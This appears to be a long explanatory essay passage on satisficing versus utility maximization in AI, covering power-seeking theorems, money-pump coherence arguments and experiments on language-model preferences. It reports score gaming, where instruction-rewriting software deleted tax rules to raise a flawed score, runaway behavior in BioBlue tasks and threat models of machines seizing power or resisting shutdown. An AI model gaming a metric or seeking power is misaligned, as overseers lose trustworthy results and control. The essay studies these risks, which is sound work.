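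This is a good argument that lowering a machine's ambition does not remove the problem. But an agent that ignores utilities and picks an outcome at random also survives two thirds of the time, because two of the three outcomes require being alive. The theorem is about how many outcomes each choice leaves open. Turner and Tadepalli also apply it to the first move in the game *Montezuma's Revenge*, where most reward functions favor some move other than "down" because "down" is only one of five moves.

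Designers also don't pick utility functions by shuffling numbers, so what is true of most possible utility functions may not be true of most of the likely ones. Turner and Tadepalli presented the step from their theorem to machines that take power from humanity as speculation. Thorstad, in *What power seeking theorems do not show*, argues that results of this kind do not establish what the argument for such a catastrophe needs. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, finds some truth in the claim that power is useful for many goals, but argues that we often can't rank an agent's options by power without knowing its goals. Tarsney thinks the claim is more useful for predicting what an agent will do if it has a good chance of gaining nearly absolute power.

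### The same arguments against Simon's satisficer

The meaning of "satisficer" also changed outside writing on AI. *Satisficing* (2022), a survey in the *Journal of Economic Literature*, distinguishes two research traditions that grew out of Simon's 1955 article. In the first, researchers study choices with known probabilities, model satisficing with standard economic tools, and typically find it worse than optimizing. Researchers in the second study choices under uncertainty, often derive their rules from what people do, and find that these rules can work very well. Armstrong's satisficer belongs with the first tradition, since it can calculate the expected utility of any plan. Bostrom's 95 percent machine is closer to Simon's satisficer because it stops at the first plan that passes.

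Armstrong's inequality fails for a machine with limited computing power. A maximizer that spends its time comparing plans may achieve less utility than a satisficer that acts early, just as the careful program on Russell and Subramanian's slower mail sorter scored lower than the quick one. Simon's satisficer might still turn itself into a maximizer if that were the first acceptable plan it found, but there is no general reason to expect the change to benefit it.

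Sally also loses her reason to rewrite herself if every possible outcome has to be satisfactory, as in Simon's 1955 model. If she loses the toss, she gets eight paperclips whatever kind of agent she is, so no strategy guarantees nine. She would lower her aspiration level to eight, and then every strategy would be acceptable.

Simon's rule, applied strictly, also has the problem of endless recounting, because a machine that can never rule out failure will never find a plan whose every possible outcome is satisfactory. The machine could stop after a reasonable check if it ignored remote possibilities or used the rule from Simon's RAND paper, which limits only the probability of a bad outcome.

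Bostrom's worry about the first plan still fully applies. A machine that accepts the first good-enough plan is only as safe as the order in which it considers plans, which Simon's theory did not specify. Tyler's worry about leftover helpers also still applies, because a machine can reach a good-enough result and still have started something that does not stop.

The order of search can reverse Turner's result. If Pac-Man accepts the first outcome worth at least 5 and always considers the ghost first, he dies in four of the six cases. If he considers the ghost last, he never dies, because at least one fruit is always worth 5 or more. A designer could use this by having a machine consider plans that need little power first and turn to more ambitious plans only when the modest ones are not good enough.

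Simon's method can provide Taylor's guarantee, which limits expected harm. Suppose a machine draws plans at random, in proportion to how likely people are to propose them, and takes the first one that meets its aspiration level. If 1 percent of draws are good enough, its choice is a random draw from the top 1 percent, like a quantilizer's. On average it examines 100 plans, and its expected harm is at most 100 times what it would be if the machine took the first plan it drew.

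The limit on harm depends on the aspiration level. If only one plan in a million is good enough, the machine may multiply expected harm by as much as a million, and will examine a million plans on average to find one. Simon's chooser would normally lower its standard long before that, which would save time and tighten the limit. A designer who kept the standard fixed, or let it rise after every success, would give up this protection.

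## Whether coherence arguments rule out a satisficer, 2017–2026

Armstrong, Bostrom and Turner asked what a satisficing machine might do. Coherence arguments, if they work, imply that a sufficiently capable machine would not stay a satisficer. According to these arguments, an agent that does not act like an expected-utility maximizer will accept a series of trades that is certain to leave it worse off. A capable machine would presumably notice such losses and stop making them, as Omohundro argued in 2007.

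In 2017, Yudkowsky gave the best-known version in an essay for Arbital, a website of explanatory articles. He began by asking why a machine should care that expected utility is popular with academics, and answered that there are excellent reasons for using it "beyond academic habit and mathematical convenience". He had been applying decision theory to AI since 2001, so the essay does not explain why he first adopted the model, but its argument could still justify using it.

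### Going in circles for a penny

Yudkowsky's first example is a pizza version of Omohundro's traveler who drives in circles. A diner prefers onion to pineapple, pineapple to mushroom, and mushroom to onion. He pays a penny to swap his mushroom slice for pineapple, then trades the pineapple for onion and the onion for mushroom. Yudkowsky calls this a dominated strategy because the diner would have done better by not trading.

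A diner who saw all three offers coming would stop at pineapple. But Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, describes a trap that works even on people who look ahead. The diner again has a mushroom slice and gets three offers, but now accepting any of them ends the trading:

1. Pay a penny and keep the mushroom slice.
2. Swap it for onion.
3. Swap it for pineapple.

The diner reasons backward. If he reached the last offer, he would take the pineapple, so refusing the onion would leave him with pineapple. He prefers onion, so he would accept it. Refusing the first offer would therefore leave him with onion, and he prefers mushroom, even at the price of a penny. So he pays, although he could have kept his slice for free by refusing every offer.

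This is a good argument against circular preferences, but Simon's chooser has none. She may sort outcomes into satisfactory and unsatisfactory, or compare them separately on salary and climate. Either way, a series of improvements never brings her back to where she started.

Yudkowsky described a similar trap for people who violate the independence axiom, as many of Kahneman and Tversky's subjects did. Suppose a woman prefers $1 million for certain to a 90 percent chance of $5 million, but prefers a 45 percent chance of $5 million to a 50 percent chance of $1 million. If a coin lands heads, she gets nothing. If it lands tails, she gets whichever of the first two options a switch is set to, and the switch starts on the certain million. Before the toss, she pays a penny to set the switch to the 90 percent gamble. If the coin lands tails, she pays another penny to set it back.

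She could avoid this by choosing a setting before the toss and keeping to it. *On The Independence Axiom* (2026) argues that agents can drop independence without becoming exploitable, and that the most stable agents may be among those that violate it. Gustafsson thinks that sticking to a plan like this creates its own problems.

Simon's strictest rule violates independence too. A jobseeker who accepts only options whose every outcome is satisfactory rates a 99 percent chance of a good job the same as no chance, so she might give the chance away for nothing. Simon's rule that limits the probability of a bad outcome has the same problem at a lower threshold. If the limit is one third, she might give away a 60 percent chance of a good job. She would avoid these losses if she kept anything she had no reason to give up.

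### Jobs that do not compare

Simon's jobseeker has no common measure for salary and climate, so she leaves some jobs unranked, which violates the completeness axiom. She might, for example, consider one job better than another only if it scores higher on salary or climate and no lower on the other.

| Job | Salary | Climate |
|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 5 |
| B | 5 | 9 |
| A− | 8 | 5 |

She prefers A to A−, but does not rank B against either. This differs from indifference, because if she were indifferent between A and B, any raise in A's salary would make her choose A. In fact, she would still be undecided if A's salary were 9.1.

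Suppose she has job A, and someone offers her B in exchange. She does not prefer A to B, so she may accept. Then someone offers her A− for B, and again she may accept. She has lost a point of salary and gained nothing. The philosopher Ruth Chang suggested this trap in 1997.

Whether it works on Simon's chooser depends on her standard and on how she breaks ties. If she wants a salary of at least 6, B fails and she keeps A. If she wants at least 5 on both counts, all three jobs are satisfactory. In Simon's model, she takes the first satisfactory job and stops looking, so she still keeps A. If she instead considers every offer and tosses a coin each time, she ends up with A− a quarter of the time. If she always takes the newest satisfactory job, she ends up with A− every time.

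Her standard also limits her losses. Without it, she might swap A for a job with a salary of 1 and a climate of 10, then swap that for one with a salary of 2 and a climate of 5, losing seven points of salary in two trades. If she insists on at least 5 for both salary and climate, she refuses the first swap, and no series of trades can bring her salary below 5.

She may not have lost anything by her own standards, either. If she cares only whether a job is satisfactory, A− is as good to her as A. Her preferences are then complete, and we can describe them with a utility of 1 for every satisfactory job and 0 for the rest. As long as she knows what each job is like, she maximizes this utility by taking the first satisfactory one, so this kind of satisficer is already coherent.

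### Remembering what she gave up

A jobseeker who cares about every point of salary needs more protection. *There are no coherence theorems* (Thornley, 2023) proposes that she never take an option worse than one she has already turned down. If she has given up A for B, she then refuses A− and keeps B. She loses nothing by her own standards, because she does not prefer A− to B.

Thornley showed that the rule never makes her act against her preferences if they are transitive, she knows which offers are coming and she looks ahead. Suppose that after giving up A she had to choose between A− and a job with a salary of 7 and a climate of 5. The rule would forbid A−, the better of the two. But both are worse than A, so if she had looked ahead, she would never have given up A.

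Gustafsson rejects rules of this kind because he thinks a choice should depend only on what the jobseeker can still get. When she compares B with A−, job A is gone, so he regards it as a sunk cost. Her mistake was to give up A, a trade that a cautious jobseeker would have refused because it could lead to something worse than A but not to anything better.

He then shows how to exploit her caution. She again starts with A, and the trading ends once she accepts an offer. The table works backward from the last of four offers, with each job's salary and climate in parentheses.

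| Offer | If she refuses | What she does |
|---|---|---|
| Fourth: B− (5, 8) | She keeps A (9, 5) | Either |
| Third: B (5, 9) | She gets A or B− | Accepts, because B− is worse than B and A is no better |
| Second: A−− (7, 5) | She gets B | Either |
| First: A− (8, 5) | She gets A−− or B | Accepts, because A−− is worse than A− and B is no better |

So she takes the first offer and ends up with A−, although she could have kept A by refusing all four. Her caution requires her to make this losing trade, whereas an agent in Chang's trap is merely permitted to make the trades that lead to a loss.

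Thornley's rule protects her here too, because she refuses A−− once she has turned down A−, and refuses B− once she has turned down B. If she refuses the first offer, she can then end up only with A or B, and neither is worse than A−.

Thornley has the better argument about what advanced machines will do. A designer can build a machine that remembers which options it gave up, and the machine would have little reason to drop a rule that prevents losses and never conflicts with its preferences. Gustafsson is asking what rationality requires, and it is fair to ask why a rational person should care about a job she can no longer have.

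### What the theorems assume

Yudkowsky admitted that his demonstrations were not proofs and referred readers to formal theorems. Thornley checked the theorems that writers on AI risk had cited and found that none of them shows that an agent must maximize expected utility to avoid dominated strategies:

- The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem is about which preferences a utility function can represent. It does not mention losses.
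- Dutch book arguments show that a bettor with inconsistent probabilities will accept bets that lose money whatever happens. They restrict beliefs, not preferences.
- Abraham Wald's complete class theorem, which Yudkowsky considered the real argument, does connect dominated strategies with expected utility. But it assumes complete and transitive preferences from the start.

Thornley traces the mistake to Omohundro's 2007 paper, which left out the completeness axiom. Gustafsson's arguments for the other axioms also assume completeness, so they might not apply to an agent with incomplete preferences either.

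Rohin Shah, an AI researcher, replied that every theorem has assumptions and that no plain-English summary can list them all. He and Thornley soon agreed that an agent with complete and transitive preferences must act like a maximizer if it avoids dominated strategies, and that no theorem they discussed shows this without those assumptions. They still disagreed about whether earlier writers had made a serious error by leaving the assumptions out. The omission is serious at least for Simon's chooser, because Simon had rejected completeness in 1955.

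### Missed gains

A jobseeker who trades only when she clearly prefers the new job avoids losses, but she can miss gains. Suppose she has job A−, which is worse than job A, and can swap it for B, and then B for A. If she has no clear preference between A− and B, she refuses the first swap and keeps A−, although the two swaps would have brought her A.

*Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (Petersen, 2023) offers a rule that covers both problems. The jobseeker compares whole plans and chooses any that no other available plan beats. Swapping twice beats keeping A−, so she rules out keeping it. Petersen proved that such an agent neither accepts sure losses nor forgoes sure gains, even if it is uncertain what will happen.

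The best argument for completeness is about trade-offs across many choices, and it does not depend on anyone exploiting the agent. In Yudkowsky's example, Alice has 8 apples and 1 orange. She trades 8 apples for 2 oranges, then trades one orange for 2 apples and another for 3, which leaves her with 5 apples and 1 orange. She could have avoided this loss by valuing an orange at the same number of apples throughout.

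The alignment researcher John Wentworth argued in 2019 that an agent could leave options unranked without wasting anything. He reversed himself in *Why Not Subagents?* (2023), written with Lorell, which concluded that incomplete preferences do imply a dominated strategy. On this view, the jobseeker is like a committee, with one member who cares about salary and another who cares about climate. Each can veto any change, but both may gain by making a deal in advance.

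Suppose her present job scores 5 for both salary and climate. A coin toss will determine whether she can swap it for a job with a salary of 9 and a climate of 4, or for one with a salary of 4 and a climate of 9. If the committee waits for the toss, one member will veto the swap. If it agrees beforehand to accept either job, her expected score is 6.5 for each. The more such deals she makes, the more she acts as if she had a fixed rate of exchange between salary and climate.

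A jobseeker who follows Petersen's rule can make this deal, because the plan to swap has a higher average on both counts. She still does not have to rank A against B when those are the only jobs on offer. A critic of *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* objected that the agent then settles its preferences at the start instead of gradually. Petersen replied with the example of a hungry and thirsty mule that cannot compare hay with water. Once it starts walking toward the hay, we can predict where it will end up, but it could just as well have picked the water. Petersen also proved that even an agent that keeps meeting unforeseen options will always leave some options unranked.

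The committee's deal also depends on a disputed assumption about gambles. Neither of the new jobs is better than the one she has, yet she is supposed to prefer a coin toss between them to keeping her job. In *Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance*, Lederman (2023) proposes that one gamble can be better than another only if at least one of its outcomes is better than one of the other's. By that principle, she need not make the deal. But Lederman also proves that the principle conflicts with independence for agents with incomplete preferences, so she would have to give up independence as well.

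A different coin toss shows that incomplete preferences still leave room for clear advice:

| Offer | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| X | A (9, 5) | B (5, 9) |
| Y | B− (5, 8) | A− (8, 5) |

Whichever way the coin lands, she cannot rank the job she gets from X against the one she would have got from Y. But X gives her an even chance of A or B, while Y gives her an even chance of slightly worse versions of the same jobs. *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences* (Francis and Gustafsson, 2025) defends a position that implies she must prefer X. This seems right, and she can prefer X without ranking A against B.

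Often, though, Simon's chooser does not know the odds. Many people would rather bet on a ball from an urn with 50 red and 50 black balls than on one from an urn with an unknown mix, whichever color they have to bet on. Elga and Gustafsson (2026), in *Money pumps for agents who are ambiguity-averse or ambiguity-seeking*, argue that people with such preferences will give up something they could have kept for free and gain nothing in return. Their argument assumes less than earlier ones and, in particular, does not assume that people expect to choose rationally after they have made an irrational choice. The argument may count against a satisficer who treats every unknown risk as too high.

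### Coherent behavior without goals

Even a perfectly coherent machine might not pursue anything in the world. Shah pointed out in 2018 that any behavior maximizes some utility function. A robot that only twitches, for example, maximizes a function that assigns 1 to each twitch and 0 to anything else. Coherence alone therefore does not imply that a machine will gather resources or resist being switched off. That conclusion requires a separate argument that the machine has preferences about outcomes, and Shah thought there were plausible arguments of this kind.

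Grace (2021), writing for the research group AI Impacts, agreed that behavior alone proves little. Someone who pays to fly to Paris and then pays to fly home has not necessarily wasted her money, because she may have wanted the trip. But Grace argued that an agent has particular preferences, and its behavior may fail to serve them even if other preferences would justify it. If an agent cares about outcomes and wastes chances to bring them about, the agent or the process that produces it may correct this, and the agent will then act more as if it had goals.

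This is a good reason to expect some pressure to pursue goals consistently, but for a satisficer the pressure ends once it reliably meets its standard.

### Machines that cannot check themselves

Gustafsson requires an agent to know all the offers in advance, because losing to someone who knows more need not mean the agent is irrational. Thornley similarly allows that an agent that cannot look ahead may lose because of poor reasoning rather than bad preferences. A machine with limited computing power will often lack this knowledge or foresight, and a utility function would not prevent the resulting losses. For example, a chess program that maximizes a score can still lose its queen to an opponent who sees further ahead.

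Such a machine may also be unable to find its own inconsistencies. It would have to check about 166 million sets of three for circular preferences if it had 1,000 options, and about 167 quadrillion if it had a million.

A utility function avoids this work. Gustafsson compares a chooser with complete preferences to a calculator, which has a procedure for finding the answer to any sum instead of storing every answer. A jobseeker who adds the two scores for each job can rank any pair and will never contradict herself. This is an advantage of the optimizer model, but she still needs a reason to count a point of salary the same as a point of climate, and the formula does not help her find the best job.

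Thornley's rule instead requires the machine to remember past options. A machine that has turned down 1,000 options must store their scores and compare each new offer with them, which takes little computing. So even when a machine or its makers can detect a loss, they can prevent it without giving the machine a complete ranking.

Yudkowsky acknowledged in the Arbital essay that perfect coherence usually takes too much computing. He added that if a powerful machine goes in circles that are too hard for it to detect, people will not detect them either, so the machine will look coherent to us. He may be right, but a more powerful machine might still detect the circles and exploit them. Looking coherent is also compatible with satisficing. For example, a jobseeker who keeps a good-enough job instead of looking for the best one never visibly goes in circles.

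## Satisficing designs and the behavior of trained systems, 2022–2026

Coherence arguments are about how a capable machine should choose. Researchers have also built machines that aim for less than the maximum, and tested whether existing AI systems behave like optimizers. Most of the tests use language models, which developers train first to predict text and then to follow instructions.

The statement that such a model "is an optimizer" can mean three things:

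- Training optimizes: the training procedure adjusts the model to raise its score on some measure.
- The trained model optimizes: when it acts, it compares options and picks the one that ranks highest by some measure of its own.
- The model behaves as if it optimized: a utility function predicts its choices, whatever process produces them.

Evidence that a system performs optimally, or that an optimizing model predicts its behavior, need not show that the system optimizes internally. Russell and Subramanian's quick zip-code program could be the best program for its machine without comparing any options. Friedman's billiard player makes the shots that mathematical formulas predict without using those formulas.

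*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes a case in which the software around an AI agent optimized for a score, but the agent itself did not. The software repeatedly rewrote the agent's instructions and kept the versions that scored best. The agent was supposed to flag missing tax clauses, but an error in the test data made a correct flag count as a mistake. The software therefore deleted the tax rules from the instructions, which raised the agent's score but made its work worse.

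### Aiming for a range

*Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* (Dima, Fischer and colleagues, 2024) describes an agent whose goal is a set of acceptable results. In one example, the agent must buy ten pieces of fruit, in any mixture of oranges and apples, for at most €1 each. Because it never combines oranges, apples and money into a single score, the agent can handle goods that have no common scale, as Simon had wanted.

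A simplified case with one quantity shows how the agent decides. Suppose a workshop robot should make an average total of 9 to 11 crates of toys over two days. Today it can work a short, normal or long shift, and tomorrow it can make up to 6 more crates.

| Shift today | Crates made today | Possible two-day totals |
|---|---|---|
| Short | 2 | 2 to 8 |
| Normal | 6 | 6 to 12 |
| Long | 12 | 12 to 18 |

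A maximizer would work the long shift and end up with 18 crates. The aspiration-based robot starts with a candidate action, chosen by any method its designer likes. If the candidate is the normal shift, the target range fits inside the range of possible totals, so the robot works that shift and aims for 3 to 5 crates tomorrow.

If the candidate is the short shift, the robot cannot reach 9 crates with it, so it tosses a coin to choose between the short shift and the long one. It aims for a total of 6 to 8 crates after a short shift and 12 to 14 after a long one. The average then lies between ½ × 6 + ½ × 12 = 9 and ½ × 8 + ½ × 14 = 11, as required.

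Dima and colleagues proved that their method keeps the expected total in the target set if the initial target is reachable. Because many actions are acceptable, the designer can add safety rules about which to consider first. This partly answers Armstrong's complaint that a threshold leaves a machine's behavior undefined.

The coin toss also shows a weakness in the design, because the robot ends up with 6 to 8 crates or 12 to 14, never the 9 to 11 its owner wanted. Simon's strictest rule, which requires every possible outcome to be satisfactory, would exclude the toss. The agent also needs a model of its surroundings with correct probabilities. Its computing time grows only in proportion to the number of possible steps from one situation to another, but that number is enormous in a game like chess. For these reasons, the agent resembles the later satisficer, which has a threshold on expected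 utility, more than it resembles Simon's.

*Satisficing as competitive Bayesian weighting* (2026) analyzes a simple chooser that explores until its results are satisfactory. If its standard is too high, it never settles on an option. The paper therefore also examines a chooser that adjusts its standard to what it observes, as Simon's house seller did.

### Thresholds on secondary goals

Developers usually want a chat model to be both helpful and harmless, and they often pursue this by maximizing a weighted sum of the two. *Bounded Rationality for LLMs* (2025) proposes SITAlign, which maximizes helpfulness while requiring harmlessness to reach a threshold. SITAlign works as the model writes, without retraining the model. At each step, it takes the ten most likely next words or word fragments, estimates how helpful and harmless the answer would be after each one, and uses those estimates to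 adjust their probabilities.

The case for a threshold rests on a small experiment. A scoring model rated the harmlessness of answers from −36 to 0, and GPT-4 separately judged whether they were harmless. It judged more than 90 percent of the answers that scored −12 or higher to be harmless, so there was little to gain from raising the score much further.

The main tests used three models with about 7 billion parameters each, small by current standards. On prompts about safety, SITAlign beat a weighted-sum method by 22.3 percent on a measure of how often GPT-4 rated a method's answers at least as helpful as the original model's. The weighted-sum method did better on harmlessness, as one would expect, since it continued to optimize for harmlessness. Raising SITAlign's threshold made its answers somewhat more harmless and less helpful, but after a certain point harmlessness hardly improved.

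The threshold applies to the expected score, so individual answers can still fall below it. A model that scored −4 half the time and −20 the other half would average −12 and pass. A limit on the probability of a bad answer, like the one in Simon's RAND paper, might suit a safety requirement better.

*Bounded Rationality for LLMs* attributes to Simon the idea that people optimize their main goals and satisfice on the rest, but Simon's jobseeker had an aspiration level for every goal and maximized none. SITAlign, the method the paper proposes, is closer to ordinary linear programming than to Simon's satisficing. Because it maximizes a helpfulness score, it can still exploit errors in that score, and it is not yet known whether thresholds reduce this problem.

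### Choices that fit a utility function

The best-known evidence that language models resemble optimizers comes from Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*. They gave 23 models pairs drawn from 500 possible outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property, and asked which one the model would prefer. They then looked for utilities that would reproduce the answers. In their formula, the probability that a model picks x over y is

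P(x over y) = Φ((μ<sub>x</sub> − μ<sub>y</sub>) / √(σ<sub>x</sub>² + σ<sub>y</sub>²))

Here μ is an outcome's average utility, σ² is the variance in that utility from one answer to the next, and Φ turns the result into a probability. If x has an average utility of 1, y has an average utility of 0, and both variances are 0.5, the model should pick x about 84 percent of the time.

The formula fitted more capable models better. In the largest models, preferences among three outcomes formed a cycle less than 1 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent for random choices. The value these models put on a gamble was also closer to the average value of its outcomes than it was in smaller models. When the researchers asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire, the largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60 percent of the time.

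These results support the claim that large models choose *as if* they had utilities. They do much less to distinguish a maximizer from a satisficer, because the models saw both options side by side. Simon's house seller, a satisficer, would also take the higher of two offers if he had both at once.

The test also couldn't reveal incomplete preferences directly, since a model had to answer "A" or "B". Mazeika and colleagues treated decisive, consistent answers as a sign of completeness. But a jobseeker who could not rank salary against climate, and always broke the tie in favor of climate, would look just as decisive. Mazeika and colleagues also found that they could predict the fitted utilities from a model's internal activity, which suggests that the model represents something like a ranking. That finding doesn't establish whether the model uses the ranking to decide what to do.

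Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, tested whether a model's utilities stay the same when its task changes. They collected over 1.2 million choices from five models as the models wrote a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script, or had no task. The broad ranking of 50 outcomes barely changed, with an average correlation of 0.96 between settings, but the exchange rates between outcomes changed a lot. For the median pair, the highest rate across settings was 2.47 times the lowest.

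A model that acted on such rates could lose by trading. If it valued an orange at 2 apples when writing an essay and at almost 5 when writing a script, it would trade 4 apples for an orange while working on the script, then trade the orange back for 3 while working on the essay, losing an apple. Claude Sonnet 4.6, the most capable of the five models, had the largest median shift, a factor of 3.68, and the smallest model had the smallest shift. This is the opposite of what one would expect if consistency simply grew with ability, though five models from different developers are too few to establish a trend. Trhlik and colleagues could not tell whether the models' preferences had changed or only their guesses about what the user wanted to hear.

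Other 2026 studies also found that models' choices were consistent in some ways and inconsistent in others. In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026), models' choices between investment portfolios were transitive in 95.7 to 100 percent of the cases tested. But they violated a standard assumption of choice models, that adding a third option should not change the relative odds of choosing the first two. In *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (2026), Ford, Bahk and colleagues asked six models how much a described person would pay for various flights, apartments and hotels, and no single utility function fitted the answers. Because the models were judging someone else's preferences, these results bear more on whether a model can safely choose for a user than on what the model itself prefers.

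### Do the preferred outcomes motivate the model?

Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested whether language models will work for outcomes they prefer, as people usually do. They first fitted utilities to the choices of seven models, and the utilities predicted further choices with 94.4 percent accuracy. They then asked each model to write essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations for a competition. If the model's entry won, a sponsor would fund a particular outcome, sometimes one the model had ranked high and sometimes one it had ranked low.

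Three other models compared the entries without seeing what was at stake. The table shows how often they chose the entry written under the condition on the left, excluding ties.

| Condition | Compared with | Share of wins |
|---|---|---|
| Highly ranked outcome | Low-ranked outcome | 51.2% |
| Told to make a strong effort | No such instruction | 76.8% |
| Told it is "world-class" | Told it is "skilled" | 61.2% |
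| Harmful outcome | No outcome mentioned | 40.5% |

The first result is indistinguishable from chance. Harmful outcomes did make the models' entries worse, so the models were not simply ignoring the stakes, as one might suspect if they did not believe in the sponsor. This comparison is imperfect because the researchers chose harmful causes that developers had probably trained the models to avoid. The effort instruction shows that the models also had room to improve.

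This is good evidence against the claim that these models generally act to bring about what they rank highly. A utility function can predict a model's answers to questions about outcomes without predicting how hard the model works. Zhou and Ackerman did not test the strongest models available, and they acknowledged that the results might differ for other preferences or later models.

### Quantities that run away

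In *BioBlue*, Pihlakas and Kuriakose (2025) reported behavior that looks much more like that of a runaway optimizer. They had two small models from 2024, Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini, manage simple quantities in ten runs of 100 steps per task. In one task, random changes pushed a quantity up and down, and the model had to keep it near a target by adding to it or waiting. The model earned 1 point for each unit it added, but when the quantity was more than 10 units from its target, it lost 10 points per step for every unit of distance.

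Both models mostly managed this. With two independent quantities, they often did well for many steps and then let one grow far beyond its target. In one run, GPT-4o mini kept both quantities near their targets of 100 for about 40 steps, and then one rose to more than 220 above its target. In another, it added 15 to one quantity, then 20, then 25, and kept increasing the amount, with a few interruptions, until it was adding more than 300 at a time. That quantity ended 10,978 above its target.

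The model was not maximizing its points. When it added 320 units near the end of that run, it earned 320 points and lost more than 100,000. It might have been maximizing one quantity and ignoring the rest, but Pihlakas and Kuriakose also suggested that models may copy the pattern of their own earlier actions. Two details favor copying:

- In a task where it had to divide ten units between two goals, GPT-4o mini chose 5 and 5, then 4 and 6, then 3 and 7, until it reached 0 and 10 and stayed there.
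- In a task where it harvested a resource that grew back, it took 2, 3 and 4 units in rotation while the stock was full. By the rules of the task, it could have taken 5 every time without depleting the stock.

A maximizer would not have left food unharvested, but a model that continues patterns easily could have. *BioBlue* is therefore weak evidence that trained models optimize internally. It is better evidence that instructions to keep something in balance can fail in a way that resembles maximizing, which is just as harmful if the cause is imitation. The published tables show runs selected to illustrate failures and give no overall failure rates, and both models tested are now old.

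### Systematic or inconsistent errors

If a trained model were pursuing a wrong goal, one would expect it to make the same kind of mistake repeatedly. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, gave models the same tasks many times and split their errors into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias measures how far the average answer is from the right one, and variance measures how widely the answers scatter around their average. In this invented example, the right answer is 100 and each model gives its two answers equally often.

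| Model | Answers | Bias² | Variance | Error | Share from variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consistently wrong | 110, 110 | 100 | 0 | 100 | 0% |
| Small | 104, 116 | 100 | 36 | 136 | 26% |
| Large | 98, 106 | 4 | 16 | 20 | 80% |

Hägele and colleagues call the last column "error-incoherence". As the large model shows, it can rise even when both kinds of error fall.

The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family on science questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety. The longer the models reasoned or the more actions they took, the larger the share of their error that came from variance. This was true even for longer and shorter attempts at the same question. The errors of larger Qwen3 models were more consistent on easy questions and less consistent on hard ones, though the trend on hard questions was less clear.

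In a separate experiment, they trained networks of different sizes to imitate, step by step, an optimizer searching for the lowest point of a mathematical function. As the networks grew, their bias fell much faster than their variance, so they learned what to aim for sooner than they learned to get there reliably. Language models also do poorly when asked to optimize step by step. *A Systematic Survey on Large Language Models for Evolutionary Optimization* (2025) reports tests in which GPT-5-mini, DeepSeek-V4 and Qwen3.5 did worse on continuous problems than classical algorithms that finish in seconds. The models' searches stalled in 22 of 180 runs. However, a model that can write and run a classical algorithm would avoid this limit.

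Hägele and colleagues concluded that failures of advanced AI on complex tasks are more likely to resemble industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. Their results are evidence against the idea that trained models are already reliable optimizers. But nearly all their measurements used tasks with a known right answer, and they believed training had rewarded roughly the right thing. They worried that where training rewards the wrong thing, the resulting bias would come to dominate as models improve.

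Their measure also compares separate attempts, so a model that persistently pursued a different wrong goal each time would count as incoherent. Part of the error in the *BioBlue* runs would count as variance because the runs went wrong at different steps and sometimes with different quantities, even though each runaway persisted once it began.

They also argued that very few of the possible systems of this kind act as optimizers, so a model will not become one without considerable effort. This argument has the same weakness as Turner's count of utility functions, because developers do not pick systems at random. They put considerable effort into training models to achieve goals.

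### Knowing when to stop

Simon's chooser stops because she has found something good enough, so a test of satisficing has to examine why a system stops as well as when. *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway* (2026) ran such a test on agents that look up information to answer questions. The agents could judge that a result was useless, but they rarely used those judgments to decide whether to keep searching. Telling Qwen3-8B that it was allowed to answer without evidence made it stop earlier but did not improve its decisions about when to stop. Giving agents a running count of their useless results did not fix the problem either.

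Some of the small models answered early, regardless of what they had found. They applied no standard for a good enough answer, so they were not satisficing, though their short searches could look like it. Agents that kept querying a useless source were not optimizing their search. No unaided agent did as well as the agents on which the researchers enforced a stopping rule.

Developers can also train a stopping rule. *Adaptive Stopping of Streamed Reasoning for Language Model Agents* (2026) uses a smaller model to monitor a larger one's reasoning as it appears and determine when there is enough for the agent to act on. Training balances the quality of the action against the amount of reasoning, so the rule is closer to Good and Stigler's work than to Simon's. The agent itself no longer has to work out that balance.
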